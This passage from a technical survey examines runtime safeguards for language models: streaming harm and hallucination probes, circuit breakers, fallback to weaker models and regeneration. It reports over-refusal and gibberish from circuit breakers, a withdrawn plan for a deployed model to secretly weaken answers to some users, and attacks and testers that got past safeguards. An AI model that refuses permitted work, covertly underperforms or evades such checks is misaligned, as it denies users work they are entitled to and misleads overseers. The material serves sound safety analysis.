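A lag of 30 tokens is realistic. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, average their probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens and then smooth the result again:

running score = 0.1 × new 16-token average + 0.9 × previous running score

If the raw score jumps from zero to a steady high level, the running score reaches half that level after 16 tokens and 90% of it after 31. Giving recent tokens more weight would shorten the lag but made detection worse in their tests. The smoothing that prevents false alarms also determines how much text a service has to hold back.

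A detector can also fall behind because it is slow. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the time a detector needs for a decision with the time the model needs for a token. If the detector is faster, it can stop the answer before the next token reaches the user. At 50 tokens a second, a detector has 20 milliseconds per token. One that needs 30 can still check every token if the output waits for it, but the text appears at 33 tokens a second, and a 600-token answer takes 18 seconds instead of 12. Linear probes easily keep up, so this is mainly a problem for separate text models.

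*SentGuard* (2026) checks after each sentence instead of each token. The model writes the next sentence while the detector checks the last one, which hides most of the delay. Stopping at the first unsafe sentence saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the benchmark, compared with checking only finished answers. The stronger reason to stop early is that less harmful text reaches the user, since the token savings would hardly matter to a real service. If 100 answers in a million are harmful and answers average 600 tokens, saving 451 tokens on every harmful one reduces total generation by less than 0.01%.

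### What a running check gets wrong

*FreoStream* (2026) attributes the errors of streaming detectors to judging an answer before it is finished. An answer that lists the chemicals in household cleaners may go on to warn against mixing them, but at token 50 the model hasn't written the warning yet. Without the later text, a detector tends to stop sensitive but harmless answers, and it also misses some attacks.

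*NExT-Guard* (2026) measures when detectors step in. Annotators marked the first explicitly dangerous token in 300 answers. The paper's own detector usually fired near that token, but two others, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, often fired much earlier. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to keywords. But all these answers did become dangerous, so the early detectors may have correctly predicted from the request where the answer was going. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the detectors on harmless answers about the same subjects.

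*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measures refusals on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. It tests diffusion language models, which fill in an entire answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. A classifier that read the model's state before the answer began caused no extra refusals. One that read states from the answer covered more attacks but refused noticeably more harmless prompts, so reading more of the answer does not guarantee fewer false alarms. The paper also tested two defences that refused under 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

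He and colleagues try to fix the keyword problem in conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They start from the streaming probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude. That probe's training lets a few high-scoring passages dominate, so He and colleagues instead train on the mean score of the eight 16-token windows with the highest averages in each exchange. In a harmless exchange, even these eight windows must score low on average. A second term in the training penalises scores that vary widely within a harmless exchange, which discourages spikes on single words. But the windows overlap, so all eight can contain the same alarming word, and the method requires less independent evidence than it seems to.

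With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, He and colleagues report detecting 35.55% more harmful ones than strong streaming probes. That is a large improvement whether the figure is a relative increase, which would raise a detection rate of 50% to 68%, or a difference in percentage points, which would raise it to 86%. It could be the latter, because another headline figure in the paper, a gain of 16.80%, is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%.

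The new probe's performance depends heavily on which harmless conversations are in the test. He and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe scored 96% when most of the harmless examples were everyday chats, but 68% when they were conversations about biology. Unlike the older probe, it did not flag a novelist who was considering "Neo-Ebola" as the name of a fictional disease. But most of the probes they compared still flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long professional discussions full of technical terms also remained difficult, so the biologists who would lose the most from an interrupted answer are also the most likely to get one. He and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to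 keep its score low.

### Answering "I don't know"

A system can also break off an answer when it suspects a factual error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise made-up names, dates and citations while a model is writing them. They then asked five models short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. If a probe scored any token above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

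The table gives their results for attempts and accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the last two columns. For example, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right, or 21.2 correct answers per 100 questions. With the probe, it gave only 9.6 per 100.

| Model | Questions attempted, without → with probe | Accuracy on attempted questions, without → with probe | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
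|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

Obeso and colleagues estimate that the method loses about half of the correct answers, and call it impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. For two of the five models, the loss was clearly more than half. Whether abstaining is worth this loss depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe removed 45 wrong answers and 12 correct ones per 100 questions, so abstaining is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one, as it often will be in medicine or law.

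About 80% of the probe's alarms on that model were correct, because the model got most of the questions it attempted wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time and the probe's error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. The probe would probably raise fewer false alarms on easy questions, but the operator would have to measure this.

Abstention also works poorly for long answers. The best probes found about 70% of made-up details while flagging 10% of the genuine ones. At that rate, if errors are independent, an answer with 20 genuine names and dates would trigger at least one false alarm 88% of the time. Marking the doubtful detail would do much less damage than discarding the answer. Some of these errors may come from the labels rather than the probes, because the language model with web search that produced the labels wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered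 details in a controlled test.

### Circuit breakers: training the interruption into the model

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove a cut-off, because it depends on software outside the model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the weights instead, so that the model's own processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful. The paper's main technique is representation rerouting.

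They begin with two sets of texts. One contains harmful requests and answers. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, proper refusals. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train small additions to the weights of a second copy. For each text, they compare the activation h in the original model with the activation h′ in the modified one. On harmful texts they minimise the rerouting loss:

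L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine measures whether two activations point the same way, regardless of their length. If h is (3, 4), then an h′ of (6, 8) gives a cosine of 1, and an h′ of (4, −3), at a right angle to h, gives 0. Training pushes the activation towards a right angle but no further, because the loss cannot fall below zero. On the harmless texts they minimise the retain loss, which is the distance between the two activations:

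L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

The total loss is c₁ × L_reroute + c₂ × L_retain. At step t of T, c₁ is α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ is αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The output turns incoherent because the rerouting loss only specifies what the new activation must not resemble. The later layers learned to continue text from the original model's activations. The new activations are at a right angle to those, so they lack the direction the later layers relied on, and Zou and colleagues found that they often grew much longer as well. The model still computes a probability for every possible token, but the probabilities no longer fit the text. Each nonsense token then joins the context for the next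 one, which makes recovery unlikely. Zou and colleagues suggested rerouting towards a refusal or the marker that ends an answer, either of which might have produced readable output, but they left this to later work.

The results looked excellent in 2024. The average attack success rate in the table covers ten conditions, including a plain request with no trick.

| | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Mistral 7B, before → after |
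|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |
| Attack success rate when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| MT-Bench, a test of following instructions | 8.05 → 8.00 | 7.60 → 7.53 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8% → 68.3% | 65.4% → 65.4% |
| Refusals on 500 ordinary requests | 2.2% → 6.2% | 2.0% → 3.4% |

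The drop in the second row is the most striking. If an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's how", the model is already past the point where it would normally refuse. Rerouting still works because it responds to harmful content anywhere in the answer. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but Llama 3 refused 31 of 500 ordinary requests, up from 11.

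Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train probes that stop the answer and insert a refusal as soon as any token looks harmful. They set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did. On a smaller set of attacks against Llama 3, the average success rate was 32.6% without protection, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, the rates were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The probe's test was easier because the attackers did not know about it. Still, the probe achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks, and it is much easier to manage. An operator can raise its threshold, log its alarms or turn it off within minutes, whereas correcting a false alarm in a rerouted model means training it again.

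### What later tests of circuit breakers found

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrained circuit breakers to resist attacks spread over several messages. It tested the models on ActorAttack, one such attack, and on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The last column gives the results for the paper's own method, also called X-Boundary.

| Model | Test | Original model | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
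|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Successful attacks | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Successful attacks | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 1.7% | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Successful attacks | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 4.3% | 55.0% | 10.3% |

The circuit breakers stopped most of the attacks, but the models refused between a third and more than half of the harmless prompts. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by less than one point, since exam questions rarely sound dangerous. According to Lu and colleagues, the models refuse harmless questions such as "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" because these produce activations close to those of harmful requests, so rerouting disrupts both. Their method adds a third loss term that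 pushes borderline harmless questions away from refusals. This removed most of the extra refusals on OR-Bench. On another test, PHTest, Llama 3 still refused 29% of harmless prompts, compared with 52% with circuit breakers and 14% originally.

Counting refusals can miss the damage. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) examined how models with circuit breakers answered 1,320 harmless prompts that look harmful, from a harder part of OR-Bench. Gibberish, including strings like "://://icerichier", made up 77.1% of Llama 3's answers and 22.1% of Mistral's. Llama 3's refusal rate fell by 48.6 percentage points, so anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that circuit breakers made it more helpful. MMLU scores again fell by less than two points. Zou and colleagues had counted gibberish as refusal, so their 6.2% includes any gibberish. Their figure is low because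 they used ordinary requests, few of which come close to a forbidden subject.

Lu et al. and Wertheizer et al. were both promoting methods that compete with circuit breakers, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses. But they found damage using different prompts and different measures. Neither found much damage on the general exams that had made circuit breakers look harmless.

The robustness did not last either. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks designed against circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of the requests from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had used. Wertheizer and colleagues add that attacks on the numerical form of a model's input can get around all defences of this type, including theirs. These attacks require access to the model's inner workings, which anyone who downloads an open model has. The low success rates of 2024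 were measured on small models against that year's attacks, so a developer should not expect them to hold against a determined attacker today.

### What to tell a blocked user

A block notice should state that a safety system stopped the answer. Otherwise the user may mistake the block for a technical fault and keep sending the same request. If the system cut the stream, the notice should also state that the text on the screen is incomplete, especially when it is code or instructions. Naming the general subject, such as biology or computer security, helps a harmless user rephrase or supply context. The notice should also explain how to contest the decision and whether the alarm affects the user's account.

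The notice should not show the detector's score, because an attacker could try many versions of a request and keep the ones that lower it. Cutting off an answer mid-stream already reveals that one of the last few dozen tokens probably triggered the detector. Refusing after checking the full answer reveals only that something in it was unacceptable.

When the probe blocks a suspected factual error, replying "I don't know" can mislead, because the model may have had the right answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, about one in five of the answers the probe withheld was correct. The system could instead explain that it stopped because a detail looked unreliable, and offer to show the answer with a warning. That offer would be reasonable for the birthplace of a minor politician but irresponsible for weapons instructions.

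Circuit breakers give the user no notice, since no detector fires and the user sees only nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that recognises rerouted activations, stops the answer and explains that the request appears harmful. Under the defence that Wertheizer and colleagues built, the model often doesn't refuse but writes a fluent answer with no usable content, for instance about an invented device called the "Cerebro-Reader 3000". This is harder to notice than nonsense, and a harmless user might never realise that a safeguard had interfered.

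Some providers let professionals whose work is repeatedly blocked apply for broader access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, lists what everyone can do with its generally available models, including secure code review, fixing known flaws and finding vulnerabilities in one's own code. It warns that safety classifiers may interrupt other security work, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works. Affected security professionals can apply by describing their work, verifying their identity and confirming that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information.

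Access has three levels. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, and only on a paid plan. Organisations that want the highest undergo a review that involves the US government. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Approval does not remove every block. Anthropic advises members who are still blocked to check that an administrator has activated the access and that the work falls within the approved level.

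The published list helps security researchers see in advance which work might be interrupted. But the programme changes what a user may do in future and does not review individual blocks. Someone who loses an answer halfway through investigating a break-in may have to wait more than a week, and a student who asked one innocent question about malware has little reason to apply.

Reviewing appealed blocks can take little time if the detector rarely fires. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 blocks. If one user in ten appeals and each review takes five minutes, the reviewers need about four hours. At a flag rate of 1%, they would need more than 80. A reviewer could restore a wrongly withheld answer and pass the case to the team that trains the detector. The operator still has to review a random sample of blocks to estimate the detector's precision, because harmless users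 are more likely to appeal than attackers. But several appeals from people in the same profession can reveal a type of false alarm that a small random sample would miss.

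## Handing the request to a weaker model, openly or in secret

A system can also respond to an alarm with fallback, which means passing the request to a model that is less capable of doing harm. A harmless user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and a harmful user gets only as much help as the weaker model can give. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic used fallback openly for some subjects. For another, it planned to weaken the model's answers without telling the user, but dropped the plan the next day.

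### What happens to the conversation and the bill

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 adds detectors for several subjects, which Anthropic calls separate AI systems in its launch post. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), hacking detection starts with a probe on Claude's activations that screens all traffic, a step the post leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues built the same kind of cascade. Anthropic describes the biology detectors only as small automated AI systems, and most of its figures cover whole systems. The case is therefore only weak evidence about how well activations reveal misuse, though it is good evidence about what happens after an alarm.

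When a detector fires in one of Anthropic's apps, the system reruns the request on an Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and keeps the conversation there. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the user can switch back, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the detector again. The detectors also read files, search results and stored memories, so a sentence in a document someone else wrote can also move the user to the weaker model.

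Anthropic's API refuses flagged requests to Fable 5 by default, so programmers who want fallback have to ask for it in every call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a retry button often builds its own request and can leave the setting out. If several agents share a task, only the agent whose request was flagged changes model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the user still gets a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit.

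If a detector triggers partway through a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays and Opus continues from there. Opus receives that text but not Fable's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. This avoids broken-off answers, but it also lets the weaker model build on the stronger one's work. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the detectors flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Fable's work probably gave Opus little help, since Fable 5 made no progress in the hacking tests that Anthropic ran with blocking instead of fallback.

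At launch, a request blocked before the first output token cost nothing. If the system blocked it later, the user paid for the input and the text already sent, and the weaker model's answer cost its normal price. Switching models would usually add another charge, because providers keep a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, and each model needs its own. Creating a cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, but Anthropic charged fallbacks as if the cache already existed, at a tenth of the normal input price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the user paid for the equivalent of 10,000 input tokens instead of at least 125,000.

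Anthropic now charges for requests blocked before any output if the alarm concerns biology, the development of advanced language models, or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another on its output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says these categories have the fewest false alarms. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a false alarm on a 50,000-token biology request would add 50 cents to the price of the Opus answer. Requests blocked for hacking before any output are still free.

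### Why fallback costs a harmless user less

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's detectors flagged, but 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus therefore correctly answered about 38% of all the questions, which would have gone unanswered if flagged requests had been blocked.

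A simpler argument for fallback also applies after a stronger model is released. A biologist whose request was mistakenly flagged and sent to Opus 4.8 in June still got what had been Anthropic's best generally available model a day earlier. Apart from the delay and any extra charge, the biologist missed only the newer model's improvements.

Fallback lowers c, the loss from acting on a harmless request, in the rule for setting thresholds. Refusal, with a loss of 10 units on a harmless request and a benefit of 100 on a harmful one, was worthwhile when the probability of harm was above 9.1%. If fallback instead has a loss of 1 unit and a benefit of 80, because the weaker model still gives some help with harmful requests, it is worthwhile when that probability is above 1/81, or 1.2%.

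This explains how Anthropic could let its detectors fire so often. At launch they triggered in just under 5% of sessions, while the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges, but few companies would be willing to refuse something in one session out of twenty.

### Protection only as large as the gap

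Fallback averts only the harm that the stronger model would enable beyond what the weaker one enables. If the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker, b in the rule is small. With b at 5 units instead of 80, fallback is worthwhile only at probabilities above 1/6 (16.7%), a higher threshold than for refusal.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the task. Anthropic measured the figures below without the safeguards.

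| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit for a known crash in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Progress through the stages of an attack on ExploitBench | 78% | 40% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and use it to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Fallback to Opus 4.8 cuts the chance of getting a Firefox exploit by nine tenths, but it lowers the chance of reproducing a known vulnerability by less than six percentage points, so neither an attacker nor a defender loses much on that second task. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which may block the request a second time regardless of how much weaker the model is.

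The gap also closes as other models improve. Anthropic gives an example in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same output rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

An operator therefore has to keep choosing a suitable weaker model. Biology requests to Fable now go to Claude Opus 5, while requests for offensive hacking techniques still go to the older Opus 4.8. The next model, Opus 5.5, is strong enough in biology to need a fallback too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* names Opus 5 as that fallback for requests about subjects such as virology. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning instead of rerouting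 them. It gives no reason, but a slightly weaker model's reasoning would also be useful to someone training a copy.

Handing a request to a weaker model only helps if the detector flags the request. Within a few hours, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions despite its safeguards. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole long task.

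### The restriction that users could not see

The original system card treated the development of advanced language models differently, including work such as building the software that trains them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) reproduces it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic worried that its model would help other developers build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards.

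When a detector recognised such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but the system would make the answer worse without telling the user. It might do this by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors to the activations, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights to the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

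Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected above all to the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes his view that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". The objection applies even at a rate of 300 requests per million, because anyone doing related work would have to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. Affected users also could not report false alarms, because they would not know that one had occurred.

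Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, feared for medical research that depends on AI. Making the restriction visible answers Lambert's complaint about secrecy but largely fails to address these objections.

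Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users who notice a switch to Opus can rephrase the request until the switch stops happening, so the detector for a visible safeguard has to catch the rephrasings too. Making it robust takes time, and a broader detector catches more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives users no such feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives.

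This is an advantage, but Anthropic had announced the hidden restriction in a public document, so its targets knew to look for it. A rival laboratory can measure whether training code runs faster, and could have compared Fable's answers with those of Opus or with answers to a reworded request. Individual researchers with fewer resources would have found the weakening harder to detect.

Secrecy also makes each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who knows the request went to a weaker model can switch to another one, but without that knowledge they may build on subtly inferior code for days. If hiding the safeguard cut the number of false alarms to a tenth but made each one twenty times as harmful, the total harm to innocent users would double.

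Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard also caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched caused no measurable increase in distress compared with the unmodified model. The prototypes' failures still suggest that an intervention meant to reduce one skill can disrupt a model's reasoning more generally.

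Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. It apologised, admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and said flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time. Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the detectors. That fits Anthropic's argument for secrecy. If a visible safeguard has to be broader, it will interrupt harmless users more often, though they can see, report and work around those interruptions.

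OpenAI has also moved towards telling users when it switches models. *Cyber Safety* describes how the company rerouted requests that looked like hacking to GPT-5.2, an older model. At that point, only a test version of its command-line coding tool showed a notice, and its other programs were due to follow within days. In a later design, some users whose requests undergo extra checks can choose to retry on a faster but weaker model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models without telling them.

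### The safety margin

Fable 5's visible safeguards also flagged harmless questions. In launch week, Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?", which triggered a switch to Opus. A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sent 120 multiple-choice exam questions through Anthropic's coding tool. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered every question. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but if the true block rate for high-school biology were 80%, all 15 would be blocked only about 4% of the time.

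Many of these alarms resulted from a deliberate policy. A detector makes most of its mistakes on requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, so Anthropic sets the threshold to let through only requests that look very clearly safe. The detector therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which make up the safety margin. If the detector scores a harmful request slightly too low, it still blocks the request. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that lowers the score a little may unlock only requests within the margin.

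Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin for hacking was much larger than in any earlier launch. The company sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
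| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

A programmer whose routine search for flaws is blocked would consider the block a false positive, but Anthropic may have trained the detector to block such searches as a safety margin. A more accurate detector makes it safe to shrink that margin, but harmless users benefit only if the operator does so.

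On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

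Anthropic had found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. So sending these requests to Opus 4.8 prevents almost nothing. The new classifier caused extra false alarms for programmers and gave little direct protection against this technique, although it probably helped to end a dispute that had made Fable 5 unavailable to all its users.

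Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because, it argues, waiting for a more precise detector would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) describes how the company later revised the classifier. It rewrote the rules that define which requests the classifier should catch, spelling out harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts on the changes, then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

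This figure also gives a rough idea of the old detector's precision. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at most 15% of the earlier biology alarms were correct by Anthropic's later standard. But the new classifier may miss some cases. Anthropic verified that it would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, which is much vaguer than its figure for the fallbacks removed.

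The benefits went mainly to clinicians and to people with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Testing a model that sometimes hands over to another

Fallback changes a model's measured ability most where the detectors fire. Readers can use Anthropic's system card to compare the model without safeguards, the public version with fallback, and the weaker model alone.

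| Test | Mythos 5, no fallback | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (difficult software repairs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on the command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to Opus. Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, and Opus scored 5.3 points below it. If the fallback trials account for Fable's whole loss, their success rate fell by about 18 points, more than three times the average gap between Mythos 5 and Opus. The flagged tasks may be the ones where Mythos 5 is furthest ahead of Opus, or switching models midway may itself lower the success rate. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since each model had only 445 trials.

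Outside testers had to decide whether to count Opus's answers in Fable's score. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests in one index, counted them. About 8% of tasks fell back to Opus, and the combined score still ranked first. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways. Its overall index barely changed (75.14% with fallback, 74.92% without), but on GPQA Diamond the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

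Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry, so testers had to check the logs to see which model had answered in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those it shared with Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure how much switching lowered the pass rate.

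*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That was largely true for outsiders in the flagged subjects, because they could not get Mythos 5. But a company choosing a tool needs the blended score, measured with the safeguards on, because it describes what its staff will receive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results for a later model this way unless it notes otherwise. Such a score needs a date as well as a model name, because the service can change under the same name, as it did when the August update made the June biology results out of date.

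When fallback is visible, testers can tell which model produced each answer. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, now supports fallback and records this information. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew would have left testers no such record. Researchers measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development might have unknowingly tested the weakened version and underestimated the ability that had worried Anthropic.

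## Rewriting the context or generating again

Fallback gives a flagged request to a different model. A system can also keep the same model and change the text it works from, or discard part of its answer and have it write that part again. The changes in this section are meant to improve answers, unlike the secret prompt changes in Anthropic's plan for Fable 5, which were meant to make them worse. Much of the evidence comes from math problems, where researchers can easily check the answers.

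### Four ways to try again

Suppose a model solves a problem in six steps of 100 tokens each, and a probe raises an alarm after step four.

| Action | Procedure | Extra tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note | Append a warning or instruction to the context and let the model continue | None for the note itself, more if the model reconsiders |
| Replace a step | Delete step four, have the model write it again from the first three, and continue | 100 |
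| Roll back | Discard the last 40 tokens, restore the model's stored calculations to that point, and continue | 40 |
| Sample and choose | Have the model write step five four times, score each version with the probe, and keep the one that looks least like an error | 300 |

Adding a note takes the least computation at the end of the context, because the model has to reprocess everything that comes after the note. Replacing a step takes more computation the further back the error is. If step two of four was wrong, the system has to redo steps two, three and four. Rollback also needs some randomness or a change to the context, because a model that always picks the most probable token would otherwise write the same text again. The system can sample several versions in parallel, so the user waits little longer, but the operator pays for all of them.

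### Repairing a chain of arithmetic

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested three of these actions on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They planted a wrong result in an earlier step, for example by adding instead of multiplying, and let the model continue. They call each worked solution a trace.

They trained a linear probe at every layer and kept the one that best separated contexts with a planted error from clean ones. They then chose the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which weights the two rates equally however rare errors are. The system intervened whenever the probe's score reached the threshold, up to three times per trace.

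The probe detected planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 on every model. But the models sometimes reached the right answer despite the planted error, and the probe could not tell these traces from the ones that ended in a wrong answer. On that task its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues had predicted that alarms lasting several steps would indicate failure better than a single high score, but neither indicated failure.

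They compared three strategies:

- **Reprompt:** the system adds a fixed instruction to recheck the work.
- **Replace the prior step:** the model writes the previous step again from scratch and continues from the new version.
- **Branch and pick:** the model writes four versions of the current step with different amounts of randomness, and the system keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

The table gives their results for 65 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In each pair, the first number is how many wrong answers became right, and the second is how many right answers became wrong. The last two rows give the totals.

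| Planted error | Traces | Reprompt | Replace the prior step | Branch and pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Result off by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Result ten times too large | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
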